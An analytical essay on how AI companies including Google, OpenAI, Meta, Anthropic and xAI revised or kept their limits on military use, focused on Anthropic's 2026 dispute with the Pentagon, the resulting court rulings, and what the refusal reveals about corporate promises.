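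Google listed four kinds of AI application in the principles that it would not pursue, including weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms. It also said in the principles that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and that it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned. The limits were therefore narrower than a ban on military use, although the Belfer Center white paper counts Google among the companies that first banned military use and later lifted the ban.

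On 4 February 2025, Google replaced its list of four exclusions with three broad tenets. It dropped the two specific bans, on weapons and on surveillance, and kept the other two exclusions in a weaker form. Google still says it will weigh whether benefits substantially outweigh risks, and that its work will stay consistent with international law and human rights. It also promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

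In Google's *Responsible AI*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, justified dropping the two bans by writing that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, that bodies such as the G7 had since published common standards, and that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. Only the last is much of a reason to drop the bans. The 2018 weapons ban covered technology whose main purpose was to injure people, so it never stopped Google from selling an army a general tool for paperwork. Google had also undertaken to consider whether it was providing general-purpose tools or custom solutions. The common standards don't replace a company's decision to refuse weapons work.

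Google announced an update to its AI principles in a blog post but didn't mention what it had removed. Bloomberg's reporters confirmed the deletion from screenshots (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). When the news agency AFP asked about it, a spokesperson referred to the blog post (Fortune, 2025). Alex Turner, a research scientist who left the company in June 2026, writes that Hassabis later told an interviewer "nothing's changed about our principles", and objects that Hassabis had announced the changes himself (*I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*). Hassabis may have meant that Google's values were the same, but the old list was a set of rules, and Google had removed two of them.

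The Pentagon award came five months later. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform that runs on Google's Gemini. It had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million daily users by June, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). Most of that use is probably office work, which the 2018 pledge would have allowed.

The classified agreement of April 2026 is much harder to reconcile with the old pledge. *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* (Host, 2026) reported that Google proposed wording during the talks to keep Gemini out of domestic surveillance and out of autonomous weapons without a human in the loop. Google seems to have settled for less. According to Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026), the signed contract lets Google recommend such restrictions, but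 the government doesn't have to follow them. Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* describes one clause under which the system is "not intended" for those uses and another that denies Google any right to veto lawful operational decisions. The limit on target selection in Google's contract therefore looks more like a statement of purpose than a ban. The contract papers that Biddle obtained offer weak support for this reading. OpenAI's include a section on oversight of the system, which the government blacked out, while none of the released papers for Google or xAI has one. However, the government had not yet released those two companies' classified agreements.

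Google didn't announce the deal to its staff, and Turner learned of it from a group chat shortly before midnight. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that the company told Business Insider it had only amended an existing contract. Google generally defends its public-sector contracts by saying it checks every one against its acceptable use policies and AI principles, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. But since the principles no longer rule out weapons, a contract for weapons work could pass that check.

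### OpenAI's deleted ban

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The rewritten policy still banned harming people and using the service to "develop or use weapons", but it no longer mentioned the military. Two days later, The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) compared the two versions. OpenAI's changelog described the update only as an effort to be "clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", according to GadgetBlog's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*.

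OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix argued that a principle such as not harming others is easy to grasp and applies in many settings. He also cited the company's existing work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. It was unclear whether the old ban allowed this work, according to Army Technology. The ban was ambiguous because, without a definition, "military" could cover a veterans' hospital as well as a missile battery.

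In August 2023, five months before OpenAI deleted its ban on military use, DARPA named the company as a partner in its cybersecurity competition. OpenAI was therefore helping a Pentagon agency while the ban was in force. The competition aimed to secure open-source software, which is far from warfare, but the partnership suggests that OpenAI did not treat the ban as a rule for itself. In 2023 it also declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban against the Pentagon.

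The new wording was not much clearer about military use, and Felix wouldn't say whether the ban on harm covered all of it. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers on the risks of military use, told The Intercept that the old policy clearly banned military work, while the new one emphasized flexibility and legal compliance. Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University expected the change to let OpenAI support military operations as long as nobody used the models directly to develop weapons.

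Suchman was largely right. In late 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with the defence firm Anduril to develop technology for the Pentagon, according to Dnews' *Η Google προσφέρει και επίσημα την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. The work concerned defences against drones, which OpenAI could describe as protecting people. Biddle reports that in the contract amendment dated 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed that its embedded engineers could support combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. Just over two years earlier, the company had a blanket ban on military use.

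OpenAI has also tightened its terms once. In March, after critics attacked the February agreement, which Altman called "definitely rushed", the company added explicit wording on domestic surveillance and purchased data. Its spokesperson told Biddle that the signed agreement reflects all three of its public red lines. The condition on autonomous weapons makes that claim too generous. Still, the amendment is evidence that public criticism can improve a contract if the company publishes enough of the text for critics to read.

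### Meta, Anthropic and xAI

Meta loosened its rules openly. In November 2024 Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, announced that American defence users would be exempt from Llama's ban on military use, arguing that this would support American security and help the country lead in AI. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers with military links had adapted an older Llama model, a use Meta called unauthorised. The ban had not stopped them, but it had kept Llama from American contractors who obeyed the licence. Meta's change makes sense on those grounds, since a ban on a downloadable model mostly restrains people who respect licences.

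Scale AI immediately announced a version of Llama for defence work, and in 2025 Meta agreed with Anduril to develop headsets for soldiers.

Anthropic also announced its first exceptions in June 2024. It gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what it might allow, and listed restrictions that would remain, including those on weapons and domestic surveillance. Scientific American reported that later that year Claude became, by public accounts, the first large language model inside classified systems.

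Anthropic's later changes were less visible. Outsiders learned how much its terms for the Pentagon had changed only from Amodei's statement during the dispute and from Judge Lin's ruling in August. Anthropic's defence is that it tailors restrictions to each agency. That justifies different terms for different customers, but it doesn't explain why the public description of those terms remained so out of date.

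xAI accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" terms in February 2026 without withdrawing any military ban of its own that outsiders knew about. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, was among the eight firms in the classified agreements of 1 May, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. xAI didn't comment on its contract when Biddle asked. The company's critics can't accuse it of dropping a corporate red line, but its owner, Elon Musk, did sign the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons that DeepMind and its founders also signed. He has not publicly reconciled that pledge with the contract.

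### Why the limits went

OpenAI could reasonably say that it had drafted its ban too broadly. But that doesn't explain why it removed the whole phrase instead of adding an exception, as Anthropic did five months later. Google can't say the same of its 2018 pledge, which already allowed ordinary military work.

Google, Meta and Anthropic all cite rivalry with authoritarian states as a reason for military work. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's progress in AI came after Google wrote its pledge, and people can honestly change their minds about military work in response. But Anthropic's Dario Amodei also uses this argument to set a limit. Scientific American quotes him as supporting national defence except where it would make democracies more like their autocratic adversaries. By that reasoning, a democracy has little use for surveillance that violates international norms, the only kind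 Google's pledge excluded. Google dropped that ban along with the one on weapons, so it removed more than its argument required.

The commercial explanation is strong, even though the contracts were small. A $200 million ceiling is less than 0.1 percent of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about $350 billion. Google had more to gain from becoming a regular supplier to government, which buys cloud services and office software for millions of people. Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, similarly interpreted OpenAI's change as a way into a lucrative defence market.

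Competition made each limit harder to keep. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all loosened their rules within 13 months, and each change gave the remaining companies one more competitor for the work they were refusing. By February 2025, armies could use models from Meta and OpenAI, and Anthropic was selling Claude to American military and intelligence agencies. Google's pledge not to develop AI weapons left it at something of a disadvantage, according to Mezha.Media's *Google відмовилась від обіцянки не розробляти зброю зі штучним інтелектом* (2025), citing the Washington Post.

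Google's staff have lost much of their power to deter military work. In 2018, their protests ended a contract. In April 2026, about 600 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter urging Google to reject all classified work, IBTimes UK reported. Google agreed to classified work anyway. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) contrasts the two episodes and finds that staff now have limited leverage.

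Turner's account suggests why. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract wording and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never replied. Turner also urged Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to threaten to leave. Dean had publicly opposed AI for lethal autonomous weapons and had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but he stayed. Turner guesses that Dean never made the threat, though Dean may have argued privately and lost. A protest worries a company when it expects to lose people it can't replace, and in 2026 Google apparently did not expect that.

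Government pressure best explains the contracts of 2026. The Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" terms in a January memorandum, and by April Google had seen the government blacklist Anthropic for refusing them. Pressure explains the earlier policy changes less well. OpenAI deleted its ban and Meta opened Llama under the Biden administration, without any known threat. Google dropped its pledge a few weeks after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Donald Trump's inauguration, but the timing alone proves little, and the memorandum came 11 months after Google's change. The order of events suggests that companies first dropped their general policies out of commercial and political ambition, which left them with few written limits to defend when the Pentagon made its demand.

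### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

In the same week that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it gave up a different promise, made in its Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy concerns the dangers of the models themselves, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. It is what Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, calls an if-then commitment. If a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, the developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model. In the version Karnofsky described, Anthropic committed to pausing both the release and the development of models when necessary.

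Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company committed instead to publishing safety roadmaps and reports on its models' risks. Hegseth gave his warning about the Defense Production Act on 24 February as well. No public evidence connects the two events, and the Pentagon was not asking for changes to the scaling policy.

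Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. This argument has some merit, because a pause that other companies ignore may delay a dangerous capability by only a few months, and the company that pauses loses its influence over the technology. Other developers had already given themselves some flexibility. Google's 2024 framework let it add protocols instead of halting work, and in April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a risky system without comparable safeguards.

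The same argument would have justified giving in to the Pentagon, because OpenAI signed a classified agreement within a day of Anthropic's refusal. Anthropic may have rejected the argument there but accepted it for a pause as a matter of principle. A company may want no part in mass surveillance even if somebody else will supply the model, whereas a pause is mainly meant to prevent a disaster, and it fails if a competitor causes the disaster anyway. Or the reason may be commercial. Refusing the Pentagon put a contract of up to $200 million and some related business at risk, while a long pause could have left Anthropic behind the leading developers.

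Both reasons probably played a part. Whichever mattered more, Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that it will keep its red lines, but much weaker evidence that it will keep promises that require a greater sacrifice. Karnofsky had pointed out that regulators could also enforce if-then commitments. A rule that bound every developer would remove the reason Anthropic gave for withdrawing its own commitment.

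### Revision, deletion and breach

People often call all of these changes broken promises. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), for example, described Google's 2025 change that way. But a company can stop honouring a limit in three ways, and they differ in what they reveal about its other promises:

- **Open revision.** The company announces the change, identifies what it is giving up and explains why.
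- **Quiet deletion.** The company changes the words without telling people that it has removed a limit.
- **Breach.** The company does what it promised not to do while the promise still stands.

Meta's exemption, Anthropic's 2024 exceptions and the new scaling policy were open revisions. OpenAI removed its military ban in 2024 without disclosing the removal in its changelog. Google was only partly open about its 2025 change. It published its new principles and its reasons under the names of two executives, but readers had to compare the old and new versions to see what was missing. The change did not breach the principles, since Google had reserved the right to adapt them.

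If a company revises its limits openly, outsiders can still take its later silence as a sign that the remaining limits haven't changed. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that a company drops a particular limit. If it always announces such changes, three years without an announcement mean the limit is still in place. If it announces only half of them, three years of silence leave an 84 percent chance that the limit survives, and if it never announces them, the chance is 73 percent. A quiet deletion from a published policy does limited harm because outsiders can easily check the text. The loss of trust matters more for limits in contracts they can't read. OpenAI and Google have both shown that they may not point out a removal, so their silence about a classified contract is weaker evidence that its limits remain.

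Openly revising a limit also has a drawback, because it shows that the company will withdraw promises. How long its remaining limits last then depends on the reasons behind them. Meta's reason, American security, would also justify further exemptions for allied governments, and Meta did extend access to several of them. Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause would apply to any promise that is useless unless competitors make it too.

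A breach is the most damaging, because outsiders can then learn little about what the company does from its policy, even if the text is unchanged. It is also the hardest to establish. Critics of Google often cite Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government that Google and Amazon won in 2021, while the 2018 pledge was in force. Google maintained that Nimbus was not intended for sensitive weapons or intelligence work, according to IBTimes UK. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* reported that in May 2024, 200 DeepMind workers, about 5 percent of its staff, signed a letter urging the company to end its military contracts. The letter shows that insiders were worried, but proving a breach would require evidence that Google had deployed AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The pledge allowed a good deal of other work for armies.

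The strongest allegation concerns DeepMind's separate 2018 pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which Google didn't withdraw when it revised its own principles. Turner argues that the classified contract appears to violate the pledge because Google gave up its ability to restrict how the Pentagon uses the model. Google could answer that the contract describes such weapons as outside the intended use, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used Gemini to control one. The contract is a breach if supplying a model without any power to object counts as support, and Turner's view fits the plain meaning of that word better. He says a signatory in this position should explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer hold to it, or resign.

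Another promise looks even more clearly broken. Hassabis has said that the 2014 agreement to sell DeepMind to Google barred any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. Google DeepMind now develops Gemini, which 1.5 million people use every day on a Pentagon platform. Outsiders can't tell whether the condition was still in force, because the founders may have privately released Google from it, perhaps when Google merged DeepMind with another research group in 2023.

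Hassabis told his biographer that he first wanted safety arrangements that didn't depend on trust, but later decided to build trust and stay involved in decisions. Turner replies that his involvement produced no binding concession when it mattered most. Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but that is hard for outsiders to prove or disprove, as is the effect of any promise that depends on one executive's influence.

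These changes also affect companies that have never broken their word. Google's 2025 withdrawal brought criticism and upset some of its staff, but the company won the Pentagon award five months later and went on to supply most of the AI for a new military platform. Other developers could see how little the withdrawal had hurt it. In the pledge model, an opportunistic firm copies a promise more readily when it expects little harm from withdrawing it. A new red line therefore deserves less trust than the same words would have deserved in 2018, unless the company has added something that would make withdrawal seriously damaging to it.

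## What happened when the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its red lines?

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February 2026 the government banned its products. The company lost Pentagon work worth up to $200 million, won one lawsuit over the ban and lost another, and in November listed its shares at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. This is the best-documented test of any red line on military use, because the lawsuits made public much of what the two sides had told each other in private.

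### The negotiations

Until the dispute, the Pentagon had apparently worked within Anthropic's limits without complaint. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to Judge Lin's August ruling in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the terms for Pentagon work had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had recorded no supply chain concern about Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

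The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" clause that would also cover contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines. From 4 December, Amodei and Under Secretary Michael argued over them by email and exchanged draft contract language.

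Amodei gave much the same reasons in these emails as he did in public. He wrote that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also warned that using Claude for mass surveillance could collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 made a compromise harder. It required "any lawful use" terms in the Pentagon's AI contracts, so any official who gave Anthropic an exception would be departing from the secretary's written instructions. In one subsection, Hegseth promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Amodei sent his detailed proposal for guardrails six days after the memorandum.

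The argument was also becoming public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses within democracies, and on 12 February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Newspapers were reporting on the talks, citing unnamed people, and both men complained about the coverage in their emails.

### The question about the Venezuela raid

An Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software vendor about Claude's part in the Maduro raid, and Michael later held the question against the company. Nobody disputes that the executive asked, but there is disagreement about what the question meant, even among the official accounts.

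In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic's leadership had questioned a use "clearly permitted" under its existing terms. Judge Lin found that the government's record didn't show whether the Anthropic executive doubted that Claude could do the job, had moral or legal objections, or had some other concern. The appeals court that ruled for the Pentagon in September described the same episode as a dispute over whether the contract barred the use, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

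Michael's wording weakens the case against Anthropic. If the terms clearly permitted the use, Anthropic had no contractual grounds to stop it, and asking a vendor a question did not threaten the operation. The Pentagon still had some reason to be uneasy, since a commander would not want to find out during a raid that a supplier reads its contract differently. But Amodei's assurance that Anthropic had no objection should have settled the matter before the government acted.

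### The ultimatum and the bans

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, gave the court an account of the meeting that the government doesn't dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would ever hold a veto over his department. He didn't suggest that Claude was unsafe or insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

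If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's affiliates and every other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act. Judge Lin pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

Amodei responded publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

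At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those, like the Pentagon, that depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also forbade the military's contractors, suppliers and partners to do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

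The Pentagon wrote its justification afterwards, in a four-page memorandum by Michael dated 2 March, the next working day. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

They did not reach a deal. Also on 4 March, the news site The Information published an internal memo in which Amodei told staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's new agreement were "safety theater". The memo could not have caused the designation, which Hegseth had signed the day before, but it probably made the talks harder.

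### Claude in use after the ban

American forces kept using Claude during the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ban allowed this, since Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. On 5 March, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

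This doesn't quite prove the claim by critics of the designation that the Pentagon never believed in the risk. Replacing software in the middle of a war is dangerous too, and a department with real doubts about a supplier might still choose a gradual exit. Other evidence is harder to reconcile with such doubts. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, the company's new model for finding weaknesses in software. News reports cited by Judge Lin said the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment". By November he was saying that the Pentagon didn't use Claude for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do.

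During the war, Anthropic kept supplying the military that had just blacklisted it and raised no public objection to how the military used Claude. That fits Amodei's claim that he objected to two uses and not to military work in general. The lack of objection doesn't show that the military stayed within the two limits, because Anthropic had no way to check.

### Two designations in two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. Challenges under the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), go straight to the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit).

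| | Military procurement law (section 3252) | FASCSA (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco, Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| What Anthropic challenged | The designation, Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company | The designation |
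| Early ruling | 26 March: the judge suspended all three measures | 8 April: the judges left the designation in force |
| Final ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on almost every claim | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

Under the September ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. The August ruling protects the rest of Anthropic's business, so other agencies may buy Claude and defence contractors may use it for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Judge Lin never ordered the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic, and the company hadn't asked for that.

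The government's case in San Francisco narrowed over time. Michael had sworn on 17 March that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and referred only to future updates, after Anthropic explained that it couldn't reach a model the Pentagon had installed. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors to do any business with the company. Its remaining argument was that it didn't trust Anthropic, which its lawyers based on the company's public criticism, its questions and its insistence on its limits.

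Judge Lin held that this could not make the company an adversary. She reasoned that Congress wrote section 3252 in 2010 to stop hidden sabotage, and that a supplier that openly states and defends its restrictions isn't hiding anything. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires. Its rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Hegseth's letters to Congress also left out the required discussion of milder measures.

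The D.C. Circuit applied a different definition. FASCSA covers anyone who may manipulate how a product works, and Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, concluded that Anthropic does this deliberately by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him accepting that the company did so "with noble intentions", which made no difference under this law. Rao had called AI models "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

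Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the act for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk becoming a national security threat. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reverses her view in its summary, which has her arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition.)

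Her objection is strong. Every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition could cover all of them. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. On this reading, developers escape designation because the secretary chooses not to designate them.

### Was Anthropic punished for refusing or for speaking?

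The courts also disagreed about why the government acted, and the difference between the two laws at issue can't explain that disagreement. Judge Lin found that the government was retaliating for Anthropic's public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term the department considered essential.

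Judge Lin had a good deal of evidence. The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for about two years. The private talks stayed polite, and nobody in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. The bans came the day after Amodei's public statement. In his announcement, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memorandum said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was using the talks for public relations.

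The majority's simpler explanation is that the Pentagon wanted the same term from every supplier and stopped dealing with Anthropic when it refused. That would explain a cancelled contract, but it explains a designation less convincingly. Government lawyers argued that ordinary purchasing rules wouldn't keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. Judge Lin replied that Michael's memorandum never gave this reason and that existing rules already restrict subcontracting with excluded firms.

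The answer affects how much other companies risk by keeping a red line. If Judge Lin is right, a company that refused quietly might have lost the contract and little else, and Anthropic's public stand is what made its refusal so dangerous. If the majority is right, any refusal, even a politely worded one, carries the risk of designation.

The judges also differed over procedure. Judge Lin held that the government should have warned Anthropic and heard its reply before acting, since nothing showed an emergency. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The majority thought it was enough that the Pentagon notified Anthropic promptly and let it contest the decision afterwards.

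On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with the circuit's own precedents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question broad enough for the full court, as Foretek reported. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are little evidence for a forecast. The court had apparently not decided on the request by early December 2026.

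### What the refusal cost

The agreement itself was worth little to Anthropic. It was capped at $200 million over two years, an average of at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7 percent of the company's $14 billion annual revenue rate in February 2026. Seven months had already passed, so about $140 million remained if spending had been even.

Anthropic told the court that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted it about the bans. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had already replaced Claude with a rival's model in work for the Food and Drug Administration.

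| Loss | Size | How far to trust the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the July 2025 agreement | Up to about $140 million | A ceiling, since the Pentagon didn't have to spend it all |
| Sales to government agencies | Under 1 percent of revenue | From Anthropic's prospectus, though the bans may have pushed the share down |
| Sales to contractors and other Pentagon-related clients | Several billion dollars in 2026, if every measure had stood | Anthropic's own estimate, which the government didn't rebut |

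The billions were a forecast, and Anthropic had a strong incentive to estimate high because it was asking a judge for urgent help. Judge Lin also suspended the bans after 27 days, before most customers had to choose. The prospectus figure doesn't contradict the forecast, because it covers agencies that buy from Anthropic but not the much larger group of private companies that also sell to the Pentagon.

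By the end of the year, the actual loss was therefore probably in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and it could still grow. Since September, contractors that rely on Claude in their government work have faced possible breaches of contract and disruption, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned. Some will switch to a rival's model for everything because using one model is simpler.

The loss Anthropic expected on 26 February is better evidence of its sincerity than the loss it suffered. Hegseth had made his threat to Amodei two days earlier. Suppose Anthropic's leaders thought there was a one-in-four chance that he would carry out the whole threat and the courts would let it stand, at a loss of $3 billion. The expected loss would be $750 million on top of the contract, or almost $900 million in all. These numbers are invented, but with any plausible ones, the expected loss from the threat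 is much larger than the loss of the contract.

In the pledge model used earlier, a firm that keeps its promise loses only the value of the forbidden work. But the Pentagon also penalized Anthropic for keeping its promise.

### What Anthropic gained

It is hard to tell what caused Anthropic's gains. On the weekend after the ban, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. But most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, so the downloads were worth more as publicity than as income.

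Anthropic also won unusually broad support. Fifteen outside briefs backed the company and one backed the government, according to the list at the start of the D.C. Circuit's opinion. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union and a foundation for taxpayers. One brief came from employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in their personal capacities. Anthropic most wants to hire people like them, so their brief is some evidence that the refusal helped with recruitment, though it doesn't show how many of them changed jobs.

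Investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February. On 19 November it sold shares to the public at $83 each. They closed 17 percent higher that day, at $97.17, which made the company worth about five times its February valuation. The dispute hadn't ruined the company, but investors were mostly buying because sales of a product that businesses wanted were growing fast, and nobody can tell how much of the increase, if any, came from the refusal. The next morning, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker reported that the shares were trading near $88 before the market opened. They had already fallen from a peak of $115.10 to $97.17 the day before, so his remarks can't explain the whole fall.

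A 0.1% increase in Anthropic's $380 billion value would be worth $380 million, more than twice what remained of the contract. If the refusal made Anthropic even slightly more attractive to researchers and customers, it was good business, as long as the courts blocked the larger threat.

### Conviction, brand or a failed deal?

Three explanations of the refusal fit at least some of these facts. Anthropic's leaders may have believed the two uses were wrong or unsafe. They may have judged that the company's reputation was worth more than the contract. Or they may have been bargaining, and expected a compromise that they didn't get.

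The emails and earlier contracts support the view that Anthropic acted out of conviction. Its Pentagon terms included both limits from the start, when the public couldn't see those terms and nobody would have rewarded the company for them. Amodei gave Michael the same reasons in private that he gave newspapers. He also offered to withdraw Anthropic, which a company mainly interested in revenue would have been slow to do.

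Anthropic's handling of its other limits supports the view that it was protecting its brand. It dropped most of its restrictions for the Pentagon with little publicity, and fought to keep the two that prohibited the uses ordinary people would find most alarming. A company that cared only about its image would have done much the same. But refusing also put its image at risk. The president was calling it a danger to American troops, and business customers were writing in with what Anthropic described as "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". On 26 February its leaders couldn't have known that the publicity would turn out well.

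The evidence for a failed deal is stronger than either side's public statements suggest. The two men had exchanged drafts for three months, and Michael thought they were close on the day after the designation. Judge Lin thought the record plausibly showed that the government would have quietly made a deal once it had punished Anthropic in public. Amodei may also have doubted that Hegseth would act, because his two threats made little sense together. If so, the refusal was partly a gamble, and Anthropic's leaders did not knowingly accept everything that followed.

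But a failed negotiation doesn't explain why Anthropic kept refusing after March, when it knew the consequences. It could have offered to accept the Pentagon's terms before the April ruling, after its defeat in September or before it sold shares to the public, when a settlement would have removed an awkward risk from the prospectus. In November Michael was still complaining that the company wouldn't do what the Pentagon needed. This evidence is a little weaker because the government told Judge Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said, which implies that accepting the terms might not have ended the designation.

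Conviction explains the most, since it accounts for the hidden limits as well as the visible ones. Concern for the brand probably made the refusal easier. The evidence can't separate the two motives much further, because both were reasons to refuse.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much Anthropic's refusal should change an observer's view of its sincerity. Suppose the observer starts at 50 percent that Anthropic is sincere, and thinks a sincere firm would have refused 95 percent of the time. If an opportunistic firm with the same customers and staff would have refused 30 percent of the time, the observer should move to 76 percent. If the brand was valuable enough for such a firm to refuse 60 percent of the time, the observer should move only to 61 percent. So the refusal should raise anyone's confidence in Anthropic's motives, but by less than such a dramatic dispute might lead people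 to think.

### How far the refusal vouches for Anthropic's other promises

Anthropic kept its two red lines when its most powerful customer demanded that it drop them by a deadline, with billions of dollars apparently at stake. Whatever Anthropic's motives were, outsiders can reasonably expect it to keep those lines against a similar demand.

Anthropic's refusal to drop its red lines doesn't show what it would do if a customer that supplied 30 percent of its revenue asked for the same thing, or if refusing meant falling behind its main competitors. Its decision in the same week to stop promising a pause in development is a reason to doubt that it would refuse in the second case.

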